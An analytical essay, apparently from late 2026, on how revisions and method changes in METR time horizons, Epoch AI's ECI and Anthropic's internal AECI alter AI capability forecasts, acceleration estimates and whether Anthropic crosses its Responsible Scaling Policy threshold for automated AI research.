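The only input to a trend line for AI horizons is the release date, which publishers do not normally revise, so the advice reduces to fitting the line to the first horizon published for each model. The advice about monthly data matters more to a forecaster who uses a capability index to predict something else, such as how much AI speeds up research. That forecaster should pair each past outcome with the index as it stood at the time.

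First releases become a poor guide once a publisher replaces the task suite. Suppose horizons double every four months across seven models on both the old and new suites, but each model's horizon is half as long on the new one. The publisher switches suites between months 12 and 16. All values are in hours.

| Month of release | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old suite | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
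| New suite | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| First release | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

A line through the first releases gives a doubling time of 5.1 months, because the switch hides one doubling. With the newest model at 12 hours, the projected wait for a model that reaches 167 hours rises from 15.2 to 19.3 months, even though every measurement in the table is perfect.

Koenig and colleagues recognised this exception in a note, writing that the analyst would ideally apply the newest method to the original data. A more practical option is to check for a break when the method changes and let the trend line jump there. In the example, allowing a jump recovers the true doubling time of four months. It also doubles the standard error of the slope, because the analyst can no longer use the growth between the two suites. A single jump is enough only if the new suite changes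 every horizon by the same factor.

AI evaluators can often rerun old models on the new suite, something that was impractical for economists. When they have done so, or when the first releases contain a known mistake like the one METR corrected in March 2026, the latest vintage is the better choice. The advice of Koenig and colleagues therefore applies only while the suite and formula stay the same and revisions come from new information. Such periods are short for METR's series, in which version 1.0 was current for only about ten months.

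### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would have reported by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at just under five hours. According to Cotra, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but progress might have sped up, so the median forecast was 24 hours. The 20th percentile was around 15 hours and the 80th around 40.

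Seven weeks later, Cotra called this much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours. One more doubling would bring the horizon to 24 hours, and ten months of the year remained. Cotra now guessed that it would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Going from 12 to 100 hours in ten months requires a doubling time of about 3.3 months.

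A new model prompted this reassessment, not revised data about old ones, but the size of the reassessment depends on how much one trusts the 12-hour estimate. Ten months of growth at a doubling time of 4 months multiplies a horizon by 5.7, so 12 hours becomes 68. The same-slope estimate of 8.4 hours becomes 48. The lower estimate of 5.3 hours, which is based on private tasks and adjusted for noise, becomes 30, well within Cotra's original range.

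Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally either, and had evidence that does not depend on a fitted curve. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. These projects were unusually well specified, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary software work, but they made it hard to believe that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

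Fithian notes that the version 1.1 chart ended in May with Claude Mythos. Faisal reports a figure of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, but it comes from a different suite, which METR introduced in November. As of early December, whether the January forecast was right depends on which version is used to judge it.

| Version used to settle the forecast | Longest horizon | Verdict on the 24-hour median |
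|---|---|---|
| Version 1.1 | No reliable value above 16 hours | Impossible to settle |
| November suite as published | About 40 hours | Too low, near the 80th percentile |
| November suite, if METR later halves its longest task times | About 20 hours | Slightly too high |

The third row is hypothetical, but a revision of that size wouldn't be surprising when most of the task lengths are estimates. The published figure also makes the March guess of over 100 hours look too high. So Cotra's first forecast was probably too low and the correction to it too large, although a model released in December could still change that.

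Cotra had also forecast a top ECI score of 169 for the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra's first score fell three points short, but its later score matched the forecast. For a short time, whether the forecast had been reached depended on which version of the score was used. Claude Fable 5.2 has since passed 169.

The choice of measure can matter even more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google found on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at a doubling time of four months. Some of the gap may come from converting ECI scores to horizons, since the ECI-based figures are extrapolations. But METR has long warned that its tasks are tidier than real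 work, so a large gap is plausible.

The meaning of a very long horizon is also uncertain. Cotra points out that people can rarely split a one-hour debugging task between them but can usually break a month-long project into parts. If that holds for AI agents, a system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by dividing them up. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because someone still has to understand the whole project. If it did work, the 167-hour target would not mark a separate level of ability, and a forecast of when AI reaches it would matter less.

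### Rules for settling forecasts

A forecast about a series that gets revised needs a rule for which published value will settle it. The simplest rule uses the first figure published for each model and counts the target as reached once any of these figures passes it. This gives a quick answer that later changes of method can't overturn, but it tends to count targets as reached too early. Suppose the target is 16 hours, three models each have a true horizon of 12 hours, and their first estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of half a doubling. There is a 49% chance that at least one estimate will pass the target.

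Waiting for a vintage published some months after the deadline allows time for corrections, but the publisher may replace the suite in the meantime. The forecast would then be judged by a test created after the forecast. A good rule therefore names both the suite and the date of the vintage, and states what happens if the publisher stops using that suite. Cancelling the question is better than letting a judge choose among several measures after seeing what result each would give.

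The deadline can be ambiguous too. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, so a model released in mid-December could have the longest horizon of the year without appearing on the chart until January. If horizons double every 4 months, they grow 19% in one month, so confusing the release date with the publication date can matter about as much as METR's March correction.

Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by predicting ratios. Cotra's median of 24 hours was about five times the horizon of Opus 4.5, so the equivalent forecast would be that some model released by the end of 2026 will have five times Opus 4.5's horizon, with both figures from the same vintage. If METR then halved every horizon, the ratio would not change. This approach works only if METR tests Opus 4.5 on the new suite, and uneven revisions can still affect the ratio. Even so, a ratio would have suited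 2026 better than a fixed number of hours, because Cotra already expected METR to need new tasks to measure 24 hours accurately.

### What moved the AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of advanced AI, updates its predictions every few months. In its spring update, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term refers to the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the switch to version 1.1 of METR's horizons, data from newly tested models and revised estimates of the present among the reasons. Revised old data therefore contributed to the shift of more than a year, so not all of it was a response to better models.

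The November update had a different main cause. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. Now all of them thought it likely to happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

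The biggest reason was a new kind of evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is close to 2^0.8. Even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

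They then estimated new dates in several ways:

| Method | Predicted date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Forecasting model, keeping only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", roughly the ability to choose good research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
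| Extrapolation of how much staff say AI increases their output | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the least weight. It comes from a small set of simulated futures to which the forecasting model had assigned very low probability. If the model gave so little probability to what METR found, its assumptions may be wrong, and filtering its output does not correct them. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulated futures to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. The other methods have problems too, including the chance that staff overstate how much AI helps them, but they all still give 2027 or 2028.

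The underlying estimate is also very uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. If the new pace holds steady, a milestone that was 36 months away at the old pace is now 28 months away at the low end of that range, 18 at the central estimate and 12 at the high end.

Revisions could still affect this forecast, because METR's evidence includes Anthropic's internal capability index, the AECI. They would be much harder to check than revisions to METR's time horizons, which Fithian and Nguyen could refit from public data. At Anthropic's request, METR removed from the Anthropic report most of the evidence it had found most informative, and much of what it removed was open to several interpretations. If METR later changes its estimate of a twofold speed-up, outsiders may be unable to tell whether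 Anthropic's progress changed or METR reinterpreted the same evidence.

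## What revisions do to claims of acceleration

METR's estimate for Anthropic is a claim about acceleration. Researchers usually summarize such claims with the slope ratio, which is the rate of improvement after some date divided by the rate before it. A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed, and 2 means it has doubled. A revision can change the slope ratio a lot even when it barely affects the trend.

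### Why a change of pace is hard to measure

Suppose the best models of three successive years score 10, 20 and 34. The yearly gains are 10 and 14, so the slope ratio is 1.4. If the publisher later raises the middle score to 22, both gains become 12 and the acceleration disappears, although the total gain is still 24. The middle score ends one period and begins the next, so an error in it raises one rate and lowers the other.

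Adding models makes estimates of acceleration more precise, but only slowly. Suppose the models are spread evenly over some period, their errors are independent, and a separate line is fitted to each half. Each half has half the models, which multiplies the standard error of its slope by √2, and covers half the time, which multiplies it by 2. Subtracting one slope from the other adds another factor of √2. The change in slope therefore has four times the standard error of the slope for the whole period, and measuring it as precisely as that slope would take 16 times as many models.

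Analysts also tend to choose the date of the change after seeing the data. If they try thousands of dates, they will find the one where random scatter looks most like a bend, so an ordinary significance test overstates the evidence.

A chart of the best score at each date can steepen even when no developer has sped up. Suppose company A starts at 100 and gains 10 points a year, while company B starts at 80 and gains 20. B catches up after two years, and from then on the record rises twice as fast. Todd describes this effect in AI companies' revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share rose, growth in total revenue went from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in 2026.

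### Equal steps on a scale

Switching an index to new anchor models multiplies every gain by the same factor, so it leaves a slope ratio unchanged. For example, scores of 10, 20 and 30 at equal intervals give a ratio of 1. But if the publisher stretches only the part of the scale above 20, by 40%, the scores become 10, 20 and 34 and the ratio rises to 1.4. Progress then appears to accelerate, even though the models and their order haven't changed.

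A more basic objection is that capability has no natural unit. Test results can show that one model is better than another, but it is unclear what it would mean for the step from 150 to 160 on a scale to equal the step from 140 to 150. By stretching or squeezing parts of the scale, an analyst can turn any rising curve into a straight line, or a straight line into a curve. Time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours accelerate when counted in hours and rise steadily when counted in doublings. On this view, a claim that progress has doubled depends partly on the choice of scale.

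If the logistic curve is right, the ECI's equation does supply a unit, because a gain of one point on any given benchmark multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor wherever the model starts. Only the choice of anchors is then arbitrary, and that is harmless. But a different curve can fit better and space the models differently. Fithian's re-analysis of METR's data, for example, found a range of task lengths over which difficulty hardly rose.

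A better reply is that an accident of scaling is unlikely to produce the same bend at the same time on several unrelated measures. However, the popular measures overlap (the ECI includes METR's time horizons).

Some comparisons avoid the problem because they don't depend on the scale's unit. In Epoch AI's scores of September 2026, OpenAI's best model went from 150.0 (GPT-5) to 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) in eight and a half months. Anthropic's went from 150.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) to 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) in six and a half. Anthropic covered all of OpenAI's range in less time, so stretching or compressing parts of the scale could not make OpenAI the faster of the two. However, the comparison does not show whether either company had sped up.

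Finally, an analyst can fix the scale before measuring later models, then check whether they follow the earlier trend. The unit is still a convention, but nobody chose it to make the new models' progress look fast.

Uneven stretching happens in practice. Between December 2025 and September 2026, Epoch AI's score for the small model LLaMA-7B rose from 91.4 to 96.0 and its score for Cerebras-GPT-13B rose from 72.9 to 82.3, while GPT-4 gained only 0.4. The anchors stayed at 130 and 150. The bottom of the scale shrank by more than a tenth, so a trend that began with weak models would show slower early progress, and therefore more acceleration, in the September scores than in the December ones.

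### Epoch AI's search for a break

In December 2025, Epoch AI tested for acceleration with 149 models released over the previous four years. It kept the 17 that had set a new record and fitted two straight lines that had to meet, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85.

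The 90% interval for the ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines fit the data better than one even after a penalty for the extra parameters, and the Bayes factor of 5.7 is moderate evidence for the two-line fit. Epoch AI did not compare that fit with a smoothly accelerating curve, so the result supports faster progress more strongly than a sudden change.

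Epoch AI soon corrected how the method fitted the second line, which had made the match slightly worse. The correction moved the bend by one day and changed the slopes by about 0.1. A less noticeable change to the data matters more. The 17 record-setting models included Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. By September 2026, Epoch AI listed two versions of that model, one from May 2024 with a score of 127.2 and one from September 2024 with a score of 132.7. The original score of 132.3 seems to have belonged to the later version.

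Claude 3.5 Sonnet then becomes the model that set the record in June 2024. Refitting the two lines with that substitution, and the other December scores unchanged, moves the bend to mid-May and raises the ratio from 1.85 to about 2.0. Correcting one wrong date out of 17 therefore changes the ratio by about 8%. The same calculation on the original 17 scores reproduces the published figures.

**Eight curves and four measures.** Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, asked which shape of curve best predicts later models. The simplest candidate was a single straight line. The others were:

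- separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other models
- a line with at most one bend
- five smooth curves that steepen over time, from a line with a small logarithmic term to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date

Epoch AI fitted all eight to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, the separate lines for reasoning models did best overall, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several smooth curves did nearly as well, so the data were not enough to determine the growth rate.

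WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, unlike in the work that developers have recently trained them for. Only about a year of WeirdML results came from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone undetected. Still, the three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and training is easiest, so progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

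To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early models, predicted the results of models from the next six months, added one observation and repeated the process. This resembles real forecasting, but it used one recent data set cut off at earlier dates, like Orphanides and van Norden's quasi-real estimates. The forecasts for METR's series start from January 2024 but use version 1.1, whose tasks METR published two years later. The ECI forecasts start from June 2024 but use scores that already reflect how later models did on the same benchmarks. Nobody in June 2024 would have proposed a separate line for reasoning models, because the first ones came out that September. The test is a fair way to compare the shapes of the curves, but it probably makes the curve that forecast best look easier to find than it was.

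Epoch AI's next analysis, with data from 1 September 2026, kept the two separate trend lines. Record-setting reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the others.

| Analysis | First models included | Date of the change | Points a year, before and after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | December 2021 | April 2024, estimated | 8.3 and 15.5 | 1.85 |
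| April 2026 | March 2022 for the ECI | First reasoning models | – | Roughly 2 to 3 |
| September 2026 | March 2023 | September 2024, set by hand | 6 and 14 | 2.2 |

The break seems to have moved five months later because Epoch AI changed its method, rather than because scores were revised. Of the 12 models that set records in both the December and September data, nine had scores that changed by less than half a point. Epoch AI stopped estimating the date of the break and instead sorted the models into two groups by hand. It also stopped requiring the two groups' trend lines to meet. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the line for other models is at about 132.6, a jump of almost five points. Lines that must meet can only approximate a jump by bending before it. With that requirement, the September scores would put the bend no later than about February 2024,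 although that date depends almost entirely on GPT-4's score.

The ratio is also higher because the September analysis left out the models from 2021 and 2022 that began the December data. The record climbed from 104 to 119 in just over three months in that period, so leaving those models out lowers the early rate and makes the later one look faster by comparison.

The September trend predicted that a record-setting model released in the second week of November would score about 168, with a 90% interval from roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, at the upper edge of that interval. This is weak evidence that the public record has begun to rise faster than 14 points a year, since it is one model and Epoch AI changed its statistical method between the forecast and the score.

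### Tenfold growth in time horizons

METR's version 1.1 prompted a similar claim, that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year. In a trend fitted to models from 2024 and 2025, horizons doubled every four months, or grew eightfold a year. In a trend fitted to 2025 models alone, they doubled every three months, or grew sixteenfold a year. The original doubling time of seven months implies growth of only 3.3-fold a year.

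Most of that contrast already appeared in the old task suite. Epoch AI's December data include METR's version 1.0 horizons, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 19 minutes in June 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes in November 2025. Between those two models the horizon doubled every 4.3 months, which is nearly sevenfold growth a year. The faster figure therefore came more from starting the trend in 2024 than from the new tasks.

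The growth estimate also depended on which model came last. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out five days before Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of 162 minutes. Ending the comparison with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a doubling time of 5.5 months, or 4.6-fold growth a year. Tenfold growth may well have been right for 2026, but the version 1.1 data from that January were not enough to distinguish it from sevenfold growth.

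### Anthropic's internal index

The main public evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic is the AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI. METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that METR fitted one line to the models before 7 October 2025 and another to those after it. The first line rises by 15 points a year and the second by 29, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

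That interval covers chance variation within one method. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that changing the method matters more. The ratio ran from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. The range of about 1.3 to 3 that Mowshowitz quotes describes METR's overall judgement, which also draws on non-public evidence.

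Press reports tended to broaden METR's finding. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion covered only improvement on well-specified tasks, where Epoch AI had also found acceleration.

**Earlier estimates.** Anthropic had already published figures of its own, but they do not all measure the same thing. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the first of them, from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low. METR worked out that one leading indicator in the private version implied 1.97. Mowshowitz supplies two later figures, at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude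 Opus 5.5 in September and about 1.7 from the system card for a Haiku model. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

| Estimate | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Under 2 | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| August risk report, private version | 1.97 | Acceleration implied by one leading indicator |
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | A speed-up, not clearly a slope ratio |
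| Haiku system card | About 1.7 | AECI slope ratio without the newest internal models |
| METR, November | 1.9 | AECI slope ratio with those models |
| METR, November | About 2 | Overall judgement of pace on well-specified tasks |

Only the 1.7 and 1.9 figures are clearly comparable. Mowshowitz attributes the increase between them to the internal models that METR added. That makes it a result of new data rather than a revision, although in a linked index the added models may also have shifted the old scores. Checking this would require comparing the old models' scores from both dates.

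Accounts also use different baselines. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the year from October 2025 with the twelve months before it, while other accounts start the baseline in March 2024. The choice hardly matters on the public ECI, because Claude models gained about 13 points a year over either baseline period.

The same public ECI data allow a rough version of METR's calculation without any internal models. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the second period ends instead with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Fable 5, the rate is 16.4 points a year and the ratio is 1.3. The public data therefore also show that Anthropic sped up, but whether the speed-up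 was slight or large depends on whether Fable 5 is included.

**Errors in the scale.** The AECI could also be stretched at the top, where few models have taken the hardest tests. METR found that three of the 15 benchmarks for the best internal model, which it calls Model 4, had broken or extremely hard tasks. Leaving those out raised the model's score from 178.6 to 179.7. If the scale above the October 2025 level were stretched by 10%, the true ratio would be about 1.75. Stretching could explain the whole acceleration only if a point in the upper range were worth barely half a point in the lower one. That would be a very large error, so scaling is more likely to have inflated the ratio than to have created it.

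### Four explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

If Anthropic did speed up, what happens next depends on the cause. A speedup caused by AI could lead to further speedups, while a one-time gain would not.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI-assisted research. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. According to 新智元, that growth had slowed after October 2025.

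Cotra, who did not see the redacted evidence, worked out how much help this would require. Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods. If each used to supply half of the growth and compute keeps its old pace, doubling the total means

2 = 0.5 + 0.5x, so x = 3

where x is how much faster methods must improve. If methods used to supply two-thirds of the growth, x is 2.5. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods. In that simple model, progress rises with the square root of labour, so speeding it up two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, which brings the requirement to perhaps tenfold.

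Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12-fold from the newest internal models, close to Cotra's figure. The agreement is limited evidence, because each step contains an assumption that could easily be different. If progress rose with the cube root of labour, the range would be 8 to 27 before allowing for harder problems. The staff figure comes from informal surveys, and people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

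The same surveys suggest that AI did not start the acceleration. The reported speed-up grew about 3.9-fold a year, so a 12-fold speed-up in October 2026 implies about a threefold one in October 2025. That is below the four- to ninefold speed-up that Cotra's model needs for a doubling. METR reached a similar view, with Lorica noting that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It is much less clear what those factors were.

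Anthropic's Mythos models, introduced in 2026, are more capable than its Opus series. Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic had raised a related possibility in its August report, that new tools and new ways of evaluating models had caused a one-off step.

To test whether the acceleration was a one-off jump or a lasting speed-up, METR fitted each pattern to the models up to Mythos 5 and used it to predict the scores of four newer models. The lasting speed-up missed by 1.9 points and the jump by 3.9, and the speed-up did better in 81% of resamples. This is good evidence against a jump alone, although four closely related models are a small test.

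METR did not test a jump followed by a milder speed-up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that this combination also fit well, with a slope after the jump 1.63 times the earlier one. Delaying the change of slope until ten weeks after the first Mythos model gave a ratio of 1.69. A jump may therefore account for part of the 1.9 ratio while leaving a substantial acceleration. dprkay guessed that the pace had been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and had only recently reached 2 times.

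*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, responded to METR's report by splitting the ECI record by company. The split shows the 2024 acceleration only at OpenAI. Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025 and looked much the same, with a sudden and lasting increase in slope. AI coding agents might explain Anthropic's acceleration, but OpenAI's happened before such agents were any good. OpenAI had created the first reasoning models in 2024 through large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same gain from this method, and that Anthropic got it later.

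The September ECI scores give this some support. If coding agents were speeding up AI research in general, OpenAI's scores should show a second acceleration. OpenAI's best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 16.5 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, only about 1.1 times as fast.

Two details in the same data fit nostalgebraist's explanation less well. Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's break. It beat Anthropic's best earlier model by 7.5 points, the largest single step in the company's public record since 2024. OpenAI's change was also not a simple doubling, since its best score rose by only about 2 points a year between GPT-4 and the GPT-4o of August 2024, then jumped by more than 7 with o1-mini. For the explanation to hold, Anthropic must have scaled up reinforcement learning much later than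 it first used it. That is plausible, and it would help to explain why the acceleration began before AI assistance was strong enough to cause it.

If the acceleration came from a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's rate of progress should stay steady at its new level, while if it came from AI-assisted research, the rate should keep rising, as long as better models help more with research and new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

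METR's second line includes three unreleased models from July to October 2026, while the first includes only one, from 2022. The way METR dated these models could make the second line steeper even if the pace of progress was constant. According to Brinsa, METR dated each unreleased model by the day when most Anthropic employees got access. Unless METR dated the public models the same way, the newest models appear too early on the chart.

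If progress is steady, public models come out three months after employees get them, and the second line covers a year, then ending that line with an internal model puts 15 months of progress into 12, a ratio of 1.25. A ratio of 1.9 would require a lag of almost 11 months. Anthropic's public models were much closer than that to its internal ones, since Opus 5.5 scored 174.5, only about four points below Model 4. Dating and selection could explain the step from 1.7 to 1.9, but not the rest of the acceleration.

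The most likely account combines these explanations. Something other than AI assistance, perhaps reinforcement learning, raised Anthropic's pace in late 2025. Mythos added a jump, and AI assistance then became large enough to sustain the faster pace. The public evidence supports the acceleration better than it supports the 80% share that METR attributes to AI.

### What the redactions leave untestable

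Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They remove much of what an outsider would need to choose between the explanations. As Cotra notes, METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are missing, and the reasons for doubting it are partly missing too. dprkay points out that one Anthropic researcher told METR which interpretation they favoured, and that the public version replaces it with "redacted non-AI factor".

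METR worked from records and interviews between August and October, and did not ask for or receive access to test the unreleased models. Its AECI scores for those models come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company has repeated the measurements.

METR's full report contained a table of predicted scores for Anthropic's models over the following months, but the table was redacted. Publishing it in November would have allowed an especially useful test, because anyone could later have compared these real-time forecasts, made on a scale fixed in advance, with the models that Anthropic released.

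## Safety thresholds that depend on a revised measure

METR's figures for Anthropic matter for more than forecasting because one of the company's safety thresholds is a doubling of progress. The AECI slope ratio was 1.9 and METR's overall judgement was about 2, so a small revision can change whether the company meets the threshold.

### What the threshold measures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, has a threshold for automated AI research that Anthropic can reach in two ways. One is to build models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

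- Anthropic observes or expects aggregate AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect, and also at double the fastest extended rate it has seen, without significant help from AI.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

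Double the rate means two years of baseline progress in one year. Anthropic gives the example of effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with gains in efficiency. If each grows threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and double that rate is 9² = 81-fold growth a year.

The definition counts all gains made during the year, so a one-time jump could meet the first condition. It would not meet the third, because a one-time jump is no reason to expect further acceleration.

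### What can be revised

Anthropic has changed the baseline several times. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* records the October 2024 version, which used the effective training compute of the world's most capable model and its average rate of growth from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic put that average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly thousandfold growth in one year. The current policy has no fixed dates and instead uses the fastest progress over at least three model generations developed without much help from AI, so someone has to decide when that help became significant.

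The choice of period can settle the question by itself. In Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis, the public record rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024, and doubling that takes 16.6 points a year. METR's baseline for Anthropic, from March 2024 to October 2025, rises by 15 points a year, and doubling that takes 30. Anthropic's recent 29 points a year is far above one target and just below the other. (The ECI and AECI scales don't match exactly, but they would have to differ enormously to explain this.)

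A later baseline would raise the target again. Anthropic is fairly confident that factors other than AI caused its speed-up in 2025. If those factors alone would have sustained 20 points a year over three model generations, the slope ratio would be only 1.45.

Revised scores matter even when the period is fixed. Anthropic's gain of 15 points a year amounts to 23.75 points over the 19 months of METR's baseline. The table shows the effect of revising only the score at the end of that period. For simplicity, it ignores the models in between.

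| Revision to the October 2025 score | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points higher | 16.3 | 27 | 1.66 |
| None | 15.0 | 29 | 1.93 |
| 0.5 points lower | 14.7 | 29.5 | 2.01 |
| 2 points lower | 13.7 | 31 | 2.26 |

A revision of half a point is enough to cross the threshold. Epoch AI's change of method in November moved the scores of recent models by about one point on average.

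The policy refers to "aggregate capabilities" without naming a measure or clearly stating whose capabilities count, whereas the 2024 version specified the world's most capable model. METR's ratio of 1.9 covers only Anthropic's models, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

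An index can also miss the abilities that matter most for this threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz compares Mythos 5 with Model 2, which Anthropic kept for internal use. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on the AECI, about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic specialised Model 2 for internal work and that the AECI underrates it.

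METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. The policy's second condition requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be plausible, so even a revision from 80% to 50% might not affect whether it is met.

The attribution also affects the first condition, in a way that commentary on the threshold has largely overlooked. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reads the policy as comparing the actual pace with the pace Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. Let r be the slope ratio and s the share of the acceleration that AI caused. Without AI, progress would then run at 1 + (1 − s)(r − 1) times the old rate, so

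ratio to the expected pace = r / [1 + (1 − s)(r − 1)]

With r = 2 and s = 0.8, this is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, short of double. Reaching 2 with an 80% share would take a slope ratio of about 2.7. Anthropic may not intend so strict a reading, since it would make the separate condition on attribution nearly redundant. But how one reads this single clause changes the required slope ratio from 2 to about 2.7, a larger difference than most of the revisions discussed so far.

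Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public data that would help, including a measure of how much AI research AI itself performs, and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures. This measure tracks AI's share of the work, which is different from how much AI speeds up progress. AI could do most of the coding while progress was still limited by the computing power available for experiments.

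Forecasts of acceleration can change faster than any benchmark. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. If those expectations were much too low, a new forecast could also be too high.

### What crossing it requires

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. The company plans to do the following:

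- carry out ambitious research projects on security
- keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including from its own staff and models
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
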